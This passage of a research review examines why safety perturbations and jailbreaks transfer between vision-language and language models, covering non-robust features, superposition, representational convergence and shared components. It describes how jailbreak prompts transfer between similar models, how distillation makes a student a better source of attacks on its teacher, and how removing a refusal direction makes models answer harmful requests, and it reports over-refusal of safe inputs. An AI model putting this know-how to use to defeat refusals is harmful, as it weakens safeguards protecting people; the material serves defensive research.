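Ilyas and colleagues ran this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a larger collection of photographs. In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that all cats, for example, would become dogs. The table gives accuracy on the clean test images in percent:

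| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because it consistently pairs the visible content of the training pictures with the wrong label. A classifier that learned from the visible cats would label every cat in the test a dog, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The actual accuracy was 43.7%, so the perturbations toward "dog" must have contained something that also occurs in real pictures of dogs.

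The result with random labels is weaker than it looks, because a perturbation toward "dog" may also contain a faint trace of a visible dog feature, and the picture's other visible features don't consistently predict a different label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the concern and said they had designed the fixed rule partly to address it. Under that rule, the robust features are consistently paired with the wrong label, and a small perturbation cannot reverse that pairing.

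Ilyas and colleagues also tested how these features relate to transfer. They made the perturbations with a ResNet-50 and trained five different architectures on the relabeled images. The architectures' accuracy on clean images varied widely. The more accurate an architecture became, the more often attacks made for the ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. One would expect this if an attack transfers to the extent that the target has learned the same fragile features. However, the correlation covers only five architectures, and a general similarity between networks could explain both the higher accuracy and the more frequent transfer.

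### What the theory predicts for safety patches

Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features. If a positive score means "refuse" instead of "dog", the same model describes a safety patch. Let $w_f$ be the weight that the source model gives to feature $f$, $w'_f$ the weight in the target model, and $\Delta f$ the amount by which the patch changes the feature. The patch then changes the two refusal scores by

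$$\Delta S_{\text{source}} = \sum_f w_f\, \Delta f, \qquad \Delta S_{\text{target}} = \sum_f w'_f\, \Delta f.$$

Training the patch makes the first sum large. The second sum is also large if the target uses the same features with weights of the same sign. Features that only the source uses add nothing to the second sum. Noise that strengthens a fragile pattern tied to "unsafe" or "refuse" should therefore work on any model that has learned that pattern. The patch gain should shrink as models share fewer such patterns.

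By the same reasoning, a universal patch that strengthens a refusal feature also does so on harmless requests. The model will still answer those requests only if their scores start far enough below zero. The patch that Hao and colleagues trained for Qwen-VL-Chat did not lower the model's pass rate on harmless requests. If the patch pushed all requests equally toward refusal, the push must have been large enough to raise the scores of harmful requests above zero but too small to do the same for harmless ones. That is possible, but the patch may instead have made the model more sensitive to the content of each request.

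Earlier work on image classification also used perturbations to help a model. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) optimized stickers and surface textures to lower a classifier's loss, as a defender does, so that objects were easier to recognize. A sticker covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy on ImageNet by 26.3 points. It raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 points on images degraded by noise, blur and other corruptions not used in training. They also taped printed stickers to real objects and photographed each object in 18 poses. The stickers raised the classifier's accuracy on these photographs from 22% to 83% for a toy racing car and from 39% to 56% for a coffee pot.

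These stickers show that the sensitivity behind adversarial examples can also strengthen correct behavior, and that the effect can survive printing and new camera angles. They are weaker evidence about transfer. Salman and colleagues describe using a ResNet-50 to design textures for simulated objects and the smaller ResNet-18 to classify the results. This would be transfer between closely related models, but they did not set out to compare models. The task is also easier than a defender's, because each sticker is made for one class and the designer knows which object it will go on, while a safety patch has to help with requests the defender has never seen.

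*Amicable Aid* (2021) studies a case closer to safety perturbations, in which a single perturbation improves classification across many images. It reports high-quality perturbations of this kind after training the classifier in a way that controls the shape of the boundary between classes. Someone who trains a safety patch on a finished model cannot change how that model was trained.

### Perturbations that work on only one model

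Not every successful perturbation uses a pattern in the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. The method starts with a target network $f$ and ten more networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. The attack then minimizes

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{wrong}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y_{\text{true}}),$$

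which rewards a perturbation for fooling $f$ while the other ten still give the right label. Nakkiran tested the results on a freshly trained network that had no part in the optimization, then repeated the relabeling experiment with a fixed rule. The figures are percentages, for a limit on each color value and for a limit on the perturbation's total length:

| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a new network | Clean accuracy after training on relabeled images |
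|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit per value | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 |
| Nakkiran's, limit per value | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Standard, limit on length | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 |
| Nakkiran's, limit on length | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The special perturbations fool the original network about as well as the standard ones do, but they hardly transfer, and a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about clean images. Nakkiran calls them bugs, meaning flaws in one classifier rather than properties of the data.

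In a second example of how such flaws can arise, Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple classifier can do this without being fooled by any change smaller than 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and trained the network until it fitted almost all the training images, including the mislabeled ones. A change of 0.01 then reversed its answer on nearly every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The images had no fragile pattern to learn, so the weakness came from memorizing the wrong labels.

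Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw the result as support for their account of transfer, because removing transfer also removed what a new network could learn. When they added Nakkiran's images to their plot of learning against transfer, the new point fell on the existing trend. Their reply is convincing for classifiers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also allows for both sources, and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for samples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

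The exchange implies that a safety patch's large effect on its source model is not evidence of a shared pattern. For example, the border that Zhang and colleagues trained on LLaVA-1.5-13B helped that model far more than any other. A patch would give results like these if it mostly exploited quirks of LLaVA's weights, or if it used a real pattern that the other models had not learned. We cannot tell from the resist rates which explanation is correct. The standard attacks in the table show that ordinary gradient descent does not avoid shared patterns, but those attacks transferred between networks with the same design and the same training data.

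Universal perturbations raise a further difficulty for this explanation. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) compares them with perturbations made for single images by training new models on each kind and testing how well they generalize. Models trained on the universal perturbations did better than chance but substantially worse than models trained on the single-image ones. A safety patch is universal, so it may contain less of the shared signal on which this theory depends. Yet the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did transfer between classifiers, so either a little of that signal is enough or something else contributes. Visible structure is one candidate, since the 2021 study also found that universal perturbations concentrate their effect in regions that people notice and still work when shifted across the picture.

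### How much depends on the training method

If fragile patterns are really in the data, they should be useful to a model however it learns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* with four training methods. One was ordinary training on labels, and the other three used no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. In the other two, it learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture or to remove noise from one.

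Li and colleagues built one set of training images that contained only the robust features of a classifier and another that contained only the non-robust features. They trained networks on each set with each method, then added a linear classifier to measure how much the networks had learned. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning with the robust features kept 79% of the accuracy it reached on natural images, but only 43% with the non-robust ones. The method that did worst with the non-robust features kept 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. Non-robust features taken from networks trained without labels did not carry over to other methods either.

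Training method affected how well adversarial examples transferred more than architecture did. The examples transferred well between three networks trained on labels, even though their architectures differed (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3). They transferred poorly between a ResNet-50 trained on labels and a ResNet-50 trained with contrastive learning.

These results narrow the theory but do not refute its explanation of transfer. Engstrom and colleagues had already written in 2019 that models will not necessarily all learn the useful fragile features in a dataset. Attacks can still transfer between two models that learn these features in similar ways. But the results rule out the broad prediction that a fragile pattern will work on any good model because it is a property of the world's images.

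*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers the more optimistic hypothesis that some non-robust features may respond to small pieces of things people can recognize, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. These fragments would be useful under almost any training method. Li and colleagues' poor results with non-robust features suggest that such fragments are only part of what standard attacks use.

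The encoders in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL both learned from pictures paired with text, but Li and colleagues tested a contrastive method that compares pictures only with other pictures. Their results therefore do not show whether fragile features carry over between two encoders trained on captions. By their reasoning, transfer should be easier between two such encoders than between one of them and a classifier trained on labels.

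### Features that share directions

A newer explanation locates the fragility in the way a network stores what it has learned. A layer with $d$ numbers can represent only $d$ features along directions at right angles to one another. Networks appear to represent many more by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ (of length one) and strength $a_i$, the layer's activation vector is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature $j$ gives

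$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference. It is small on natural images because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it larger by activating many. Suppose 200 unrelated features each overlap with a refusal feature by 0.05, and a perturbation raises each of them by 0.1. The refusal feature then appears to rise by 1, although the image contains nothing the model should refuse. This would also explain why perturbations look like static, since they mix small amounts of many unrelated features.

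Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between feature overlap and vulnerability to attack in small networks that represent 100 features with 20 numbers. Networks with more overlap were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could measure overlap only indirectly. A strong attack raised the average number of active features in its last group of layers from 126 to 351. They did not test transfer, but they suggest that superposition also explains the relabeling experiment, because a new network could still learn something about useful features from a perturbation that combines many of them in odd ways.

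Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did. Their artificial task gives a network evidence for each of $k$ classes and asks which class has the most. The network first compresses its input $x$ to $h = W_e x$, which has fewer than $k$ numbers, and then scores each class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap between a wrong class $t$ and the true class $s$ by $(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e\delta$. For a fixed length, the best attack is therefore

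$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

Attacks found independently by projected gradient descent pointed almost exactly in this direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the network had enough room to keep all classes at right angles to one another, all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

The formula also gives an exact condition for transfer. Suppose a second network stores everything in a rotated form, with $W'_e = QW_e$ and $w'_c = Qw_c$, where $Q^\top Q = I$. Its best attack is

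$$W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_t - w_s) = W_e^\top (w_t - w_s),$$

the same as before. The two networks can have entirely different activations and still share a weakness, provided that the angles between their features match.

Stevinson and colleagues then varied the training data to see what makes the angles match. When the pieces of evidence occurred independently, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When every class tended to occur with its neighbors in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred. Features that often occur together interfere most often, so training moves them into positions where they interfere less. Strong correlations leave few such arrangements.

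In this account, a pattern's fragility also depends on how the network represents it. A pattern that is robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the decision direction can be fragile in a network where the two overlap. This fits the poor transfer between models trained with different methods, which may arrange the same information differently. It also suggests how similar training data could aid transfer, because the data determine which features occur together.

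The transfer rates above come from the artificial task, and the evidence from realistic models is thinner. In image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, Stevinson and colleagues found that overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 at the narrowest setting and 0.16 at the widest. The pattern of overlaps was similar across training runs. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and expect other weaknesses to matter more in some models. For language models, *Signal in the Noise* (2025) reports that some pairs of interfering features recur in several models, which is a precondition for this kind of transfer. The second explanation covers whether different networks generally arrive at similar arrangements.

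### Applying the theory to refusals

No published study appears to have isolated non-robust features for refusal in a multimodal model, and there is some reason to doubt that many exist in the pixels. LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, was a text-only chat model before it received images, so any tendency to refuse that it had by then came from text. Many harmful requests also pair harmful text with a harmless image. Image noise could still activate a refusal feature that the model learned from text if the two overlap in superposition, but this is also untested.

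The closest evidence concerns text. *Safety Mirage* (2025) finds that multimodal models fine-tuned on safety data learn accidental associations between individual words, such as "share", and refusal. As a result, the models refuse some harmless questions, and an attacker can exploit similar associations by changing a single word. These words are much like non-robust features, because they predict the right response in the training data and a tiny edit can add or remove them.

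*DUAL-Bench* (2025) reports that a noisy image background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 0.70 to 0.82, and suggests that the model may have been trained on noisy images. If developers had taught it to refuse adversarial images, it could have learned to associate noise itself with refusal. The Gemini and GPT-5 families changed by less than 0.05 on average across the benchmark's perturbations, so any such association is not common to all models. A general reaction to disturbed images would also explain GPT-4.1's increase.

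The relabeling experiment could be adapted to settle whether the noise contains patterns that go with real harm. A researcher would take harmless pictures and questions, perturb each picture until a source model refuses, and fine-tune a fresh model, one without safety training, to refuse those perturbed inputs. The researcher would then test the fresh model on clean pictures. If it refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones, the noise must have contained such patterns. If it refused both equally often, or refused only noisy pictures, the noise would be only a trigger for refusal. Repeating this with several architectures would show whether a safety patch has the largest patch gain on the models that learn most from the noise.

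## Second explanation: different models come to represent inputs alike

Two models may share fragile patterns, but they may also arrange their representations of all inputs in much the same way. A representation is the vector of internal activations that a model computes for an input. If the two arrangements are similar, an input change that moves one model toward refusal could also move the other. Capable models could end up with similar representations even if they have no parts in common and come from different developers.

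### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are already converging toward one statistical model of the world, even when their training data, training goals and types of input differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and captions are like two sets of shadows from the same events, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same underlying structure.

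They expect convergence partly because few representations work well for many tasks at once, which leaves general-purpose models with few options. Larger models are also more likely to find the best option, and training tends to favor simple solutions.

For one family of training methods, Huh and colleagues derive where convergence should end. In this form of contrastive learning, a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. If $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ are the vectors for two observations, the ideal network satisfies

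$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. If snow and skis appear together eight times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 2.1. Now suppose every event had exactly one picture and exactly one description. Snow and skis would then occur together equally often in pictures and in text, and an image network and a text network would arrive at the same inner products. Real data are messier, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Captions leave out most of a picture, and a belief in free speech is easy to write down but hard to photograph.

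Rotating all the vectors together leaves their inner products unchanged, so two networks can meet this condition with entirely different activations. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, networks whose activations differed only by such a rotation had exactly the same weaknesses.

### Counting shared neighbors

The individual numbers in two networks' vectors have no common meaning, so Huh and colleagues compare neighbors instead. They run the same $n$ inputs through models $A$ and $B$. For each input $i$, they find the $k$ other inputs whose vectors are most similar to its own, which gives a set $N_A(i)$ in one model and $N_B(i)$ in the other. Mutual nearest-neighbor similarity is the average share of neighbors that the two sets have in common:

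$$m(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here is an invented example with five pictures and $k = 2$:

| Picture | Neighbors in model A | Neighbors in model B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | wolf, cat | 1 |
| Cat | wolf, dog | dog, car | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, truck | 0.5 |
| Car | truck, cat | truck, cat | 1 |
| Truck | car, cat | car, wolf | 0.5 |

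The average is 0.7, but two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1) = 0.5$ on average with so few pictures. With 1,024 inputs and $k = 10$, the chance level is only about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on more of 19 test tasks also shared more neighbors with one another. The researchers then compared image models with language models, giving the image models 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and the language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbors overlapped with those of the image models. However, the overlap reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

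Vision and language models also show practical signs of compatibility. In a 2022 study that Huh and colleagues cite, Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a separately trained language model with a single linear projection. The first LLaVA connected its vision and language networks in the same way.

### Translating between text models

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger version of the hypothesis on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained a translator, vec2vec, to convert one model's vectors into another's, using a million vectors from each model. The two sets came from different texts, so vec2vec had no examples of the same text in both forms. The training loss favors translations that look like the target model's real vectors, give back the original vectors when translated back,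 and preserve the similarities between texts.

To test the translator, they translated the vector of a new text and searched for the closest match among 8,192 real vectors from the target model. Across pairs of five text models, the closest match was the right text 82% to 100% of the time. The translator was trained without matched examples, so its accuracy suggests that the two collections of vectors have similar shapes.

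Some of this similarity arises simply because three of the five models were built from the same type of pretrained network, BERT. Their vectors matched almost perfectly without any translation. Training the translator was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Results were much weaker for CLIP, which learned from images as well as text. Translations into CLIP's space found the right text in 0% to 35% of cases, and translations out of it in 0% to 72%.

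Even a perfect translator would be only indirect evidence about safety patches, because the translator is a trained network, while a patch reaches the target model with nothing in between to adapt it.

### How much really converges

How much models appear to converge depends on the data and on how convergence is measured. According to Koepke and colleagues (discussed below), Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found in 2025 that alignment varies with how similar two types of data are and how much information they share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, then identified two sources of inflated scores. The first is the number of dimensions, which affects measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) that compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. CKA rises with the number of dimensions even when two sets of vectors are unrelated.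 The second is reporting the best match among all pairs of layers, because deeper models have more pairs and therefore more chances of a high score by chance.

Their remedy is to shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions many times and compute the final score for each shuffle. This gives a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated inputs exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right),$$

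so a raw score of 0.7 with a threshold of 0.6 becomes 0.25. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. For mutual nearest neighbors it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly had the same neighbors but not the same distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which only these local relationships converge.

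Even the local agreement may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool of possible neighbors from 1,024 pictures and captions to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbors in the image model DINOv2 and those in the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small pool, both models may match a car with the only other car, but in a large one, the image model finds a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The overlap remained stable when they let the neighborhood grow to 1% of the pool. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. In a separate test of recent language models, higher scores on reasoning benchmarks were no longer associated with closer alignment to DINOv2.

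Their comparisons within one type of data are more relevant to safety patches. When a patch trained on one multimodal model is applied to another, the relevant similarities are between the two models' image encoders and between their language models. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger pools. One of these pairs was DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which were trained in quite different ways.

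The boundary between local and global agreement is also in dispute. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. More capable models shared more links, even after correction, though the trend flattened when link lengths also had to match. The increase suggests that some global structure converges. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links connect an input to its nearest neighbor, so comparing the trees mostly repeats the local measure with $k = 1$.

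Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove a trend in CKA. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They consider global convergence an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of the measured alignment may come from spurious correlations.

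For patches, the dispute about distances matters most, because a patch has to move a model's representation of the input far enough to change its answer. Two models can agree on which inputs are nearest neighbors even though the same pixel change moves the representation a long way in one model and hardly at all in the other.

### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between similar models. They studied text attacks on language models, so their results don't cover image patches or defenses. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each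 model, about two million in all. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it provided the harmful help requested.

If the ten answers to a prompt have scores $q_1, \dots, q_{10}$, then

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} q_j, \qquad \text{success} = \max_j q_j.$$

A prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a strength (mean score) of 0.09 but a success (maximum score) of 0.9. Angell and colleagues counted an attack on a target model as successful if the maximum score was at least 0.5.

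They measured the models' similarity on 10,000 harmless instructions, with $k = 100$. Using harmless instructions matters because similarity on harmful prompts could simply reflect similar refusal training. For each instruction, they took the activations at the last token, four fifths of the way through the model's layers. Their version of the neighbor measure divides the number of neighbor links that occur in both models by the number that occur in either. It gives lower values than Huh and colleagues' version. The five pictures above would score 7/13, or 0.54, instead of 0.7.

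For each pair of models, they then calculated how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. Their statistic, the AUROC, is the probability that a random prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 means the prediction is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The AUROC can be high even when few attacks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, and these were the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1.

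The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, but Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, which leaves 190 distinct values. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer by this measure, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. High similarity may therefore be enough for transfer but is not necessary. This would fit two 2025 studies, by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, which Koepke and colleagues cite as evidence that networks can behave compatibly even when their representations are misaligned. Among Angell and colleagues' models with at least 14 billion weights, the relation was tighter, and transfer rose fairly steadily with similarity.

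These results are only correlations. Models that represent inputs alike often come from the same family, and their related training data and methods could be what makes the same attacks work on them. Angell and colleagues also chose to measure similarity at the layer where it best predicted transfer, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

### Making two models more alike

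To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more similar through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. Llama-3.1 8B taught Qwen-2.5 7B, Qwen-2.5 7B taught Llama-3.2 3B, and Gemma-2 27B taught Qwen-2.5 14B, so each student came from a different family than its teacher.

The students trained on their teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the students' safety training, Angell and colleagues mixed in 5,120 refusals that each student had produced itself before distillation. No student trained on a teacher's response to a harmful request.

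Similarity rose quickly and then leveled off, increasing from 0.28 to 0.42 for Gemma and Qwen and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. Angell and colleagues then used the student as the source model and the teacher as the target. Prompts that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher after distillation than before, in all three pairs and at every strength threshold they tried. New attacks that they optimized on the students also transferred better after distillation.

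This is causal evidence because the experiment changed the student but not the teacher. The student's model family and original training also stayed the same, so they cannot explain why transfer increased. Shared refusal data cannot explain it either, because the teacher supplied only harmless answers. Something about imitating the teacher on ordinary tasks made the student a better source of attacks on the teacher.

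Similarity alone may not explain the transfer. Imitation also changes a model's style, and possibly how it handles borderline requests. The set of prompts that count as strong on the student can change too, which affects the average. Transfer did not follow the similarity curve closely during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at a single layer. Distilling the student from an unrelated third model would show whether transfer rises only when the student imitates the model under attack.

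If the same relation holds for image patches, the gain from the patch should be largest on the targets most similar to the source model. The DAVSP results are not enough to test this, because they cover only three targets and two of those were already near the maximum score without the patch.

### Refusal directions

General similarity would help a safety patch most if models also represented refusal in similar ways. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that one direction in the activations largely controls refusal in several open language models. Removing this direction from the activations made the models answer requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. Like DAVSP's harmfulness vector, this direction is a difference between average activations.

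D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, examined whether such a direction also works for images. They computed it from text alone, separately for each multimodal model. Then they asked the model to describe safe and unsafe images while they changed its activations. If $h$ is an activation vector and $r$ the refusal direction, scaled to length one, the change is

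$$\bar{h} = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot r)\,r,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This pushes the model further toward refusal if $h \cdot r$ is positive and further toward acceptance if it is negative. In most layers of the three models they examined first, the change led to more refusals of unsafe images than of safe ones.

It also led to many refusals of safe images, with Gemma 3 refusing 96.4% of them at one layer. D'Incà and colleagues traced the problem to a component that images share, which points toward refusal regardless of what they show. Suppose $h \cdot r$ is 8 for a safe image and 9 for an unsafe one. Because both values are positive, the formula pushes both images toward refusal. If the shared component accounts for 8.5, subtracting it leaves −0.5 for the safe image and 0.5 for the unsafe one, so their signs now differ.

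They estimated this component by averaging the activations for randomly colored images, which contain nothing safe or unsafe. In the full method, they subtract the average, push only when the remaining value is positive, and choose the layer and strength automatically. These are the refusal rates in percent:

| Model | Safe images, before | Safe images, after | Unsafe images, before | Unsafe images, after |
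|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 18.2 | 43.3 |
| Molmo2 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1 | 2.2 | 14.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 22.9 | 51.1 |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. The full method reduced over-refusal but did not remove it. It also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, from 50.8% to 38.2%, though the other four models kept their accuracy. The method also worked on video, where Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for unsafe clips rose from 28.8% to 88.2%.

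These results partly resolve the doubt about whether image noise could activate a tendency to refuse that a model learned from text. The textual direction does affect answers about images, so noise that moved the activations along it could cause refusals. The common component suggests that noise could also work more crudely, by strengthening that component and making the model refuse more images of every kind, including safe ones. But D'Incà and colleagues changed the activations directly, using each model's own direction. They did not test whether changing the pixels can have the same effect, or whether one change works on several models.

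### From a direction in each model to one patch for all

For a safety patch to transfer, a single input change must move every model along its refusal direction. This is a much stronger claim than that every model has such a direction, and it does not follow from it. There is good evidence for the weaker claim, at least in the open models that researchers have examined.

The difference is easiest to see at the pixels. Let $h_A(x)$ be the activations of model $A$ for input $x$, and $r_A$ its refusal direction. The linear approximation of Goodfellow and colleagues applies here too: a small change $\delta$ to the pixels moves the model toward refusal by about

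$$g_A \cdot \delta, \qquad \text{where } g_A = \nabla_x\big(r_A \cdot h_A(x)\big).$$

For a fixed length, the best perturbation for model $A$ points along $g_A$. Its effect on model $B$, as a fraction of the effect of the best perturbation for $B$, is the cosine of the angle between $g_A$ and $g_B$. LLaVA-1.5's input image has about 339,000 color values, and with that many dimensions the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.002 in size. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ were unrelated, a perturbation made for one model would therefore have almost no effect on the other, even if both models had a clear refusal direction.

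Complete convergence would solve this problem. If model $B$'s activations were a rotated copy of model $A$'s for every input, and both models refused the same requests, the refusal direction would rotate with them. The two gradients would then be equal, and the perturbation would transfer in full. However, "every input" includes perturbed images, while the studies of convergence compare ordinary photographs and captions. Two encoders could represent clean photographs alike and still respond to small perturbations in unrelated ways. Nakkiran's single-network perturbations show that this can happen, since networks with the same design and training data presumably represent ordinary photographs similarly.

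DAVSP partly tests the stronger claim, because Zhang and colleagues trained its border to push LLaVA-1.5-13B along the harmfulness vector. DeepSeek-VL gained only 3 points on FigStep, although it had plenty of room to improve. It should have gained far more if one change to the image moved all models strongly toward refusal.

A weaker form of the claim could still be true. The border may have moved DeepSeek-VL's activations in the right direction, but too little to change many answers. To check this, a researcher could compute the refusal direction in each target model, measure how far the border moves the activations for harmful and harmless requests along it, and compare the results with those from a border of random pixels. If the border consistently moved activations for harmful requests further than the random one did, that would support convergence even if the resist rate barely changed.

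## Third explanation: models share parts, ancestry and training data

LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B contain the same CLIP vision encoder, while DeepSeek-VL has none of LLaVA's parts. If a patch transfers from one LLaVA model to the other but not to DeepSeek-VL, shared parts may be enough to explain the transfer. Developers often reuse the same encoders, language models and tuning data, so two models with different names can have a lot in common for reasons other than convergence.

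### Four kinds of sharing

Two models can share a frozen vision encoder, a language model lineage, web-scale image and text data, or the instruction and safety data used to train their responses. Where we should expect a patch to work depends on which of these they share.

A shared encoder makes the sharpest prediction. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the output of encoder $E$ for image $i$ by

$$\Delta Z = E(i+\delta) - E(i).$$

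If two models contain the same frozen encoder and prepare images in the same way, $\Delta Z$ is identical in both. Treat it as one long vector, and let $u$ and $u'$ be the gradients of the two models' refusal scores with respect to the encoder's output. Then, to a first approximation,

$$\Delta S_{\text{source}} \approx u \cdot \Delta Z, \qquad \Delta S_{\text{target}} \approx u' \cdot \Delta Z.$$

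Training the patch makes the first product large. The second product depends on whether the target's projector and language model react to the change as the source model's do. A shared encoder guarantees the same effect on the image vectors, but not that those vectors cause a refusal. Garbling the picture is easier, because almost any large $\Delta Z$ will spoil a description.

Later in the pipeline, it matters whether the models descend from the same language model. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's internal structure in place, so related models may keep similar refusal directions. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that a base model's representations help predict which attacks carry over to its fine-tuned descendants. The text part of a safety patch should therefore work across the family, but the image part should do so only if the encoders and projectors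 also pass similar vectors to the language model.

Shared web data could make two encoders respond to the same patterns even if they share no weights. Transfer should then weaken gradually as the data become less similar, without a sharp drop between encoder families. Shared instruction and safety data should matter most for patches that work by triggering a learned refusal. Such a patch could work on models with different encoders, and could stop working if a developer kept the same model parts but replaced the tuning data.

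### The family tree of the tested models

Most of the models in the patch studies are combinations of a few well-known components:

| Model | Vision encoder | Language model | Main tuning data with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenAI's CLIP | Vicuna, from Llama 2 | GPT-4's conversations about images, academic question sets |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | Vicuna, from the first LLaMA | about 3,500 detailed descriptions |
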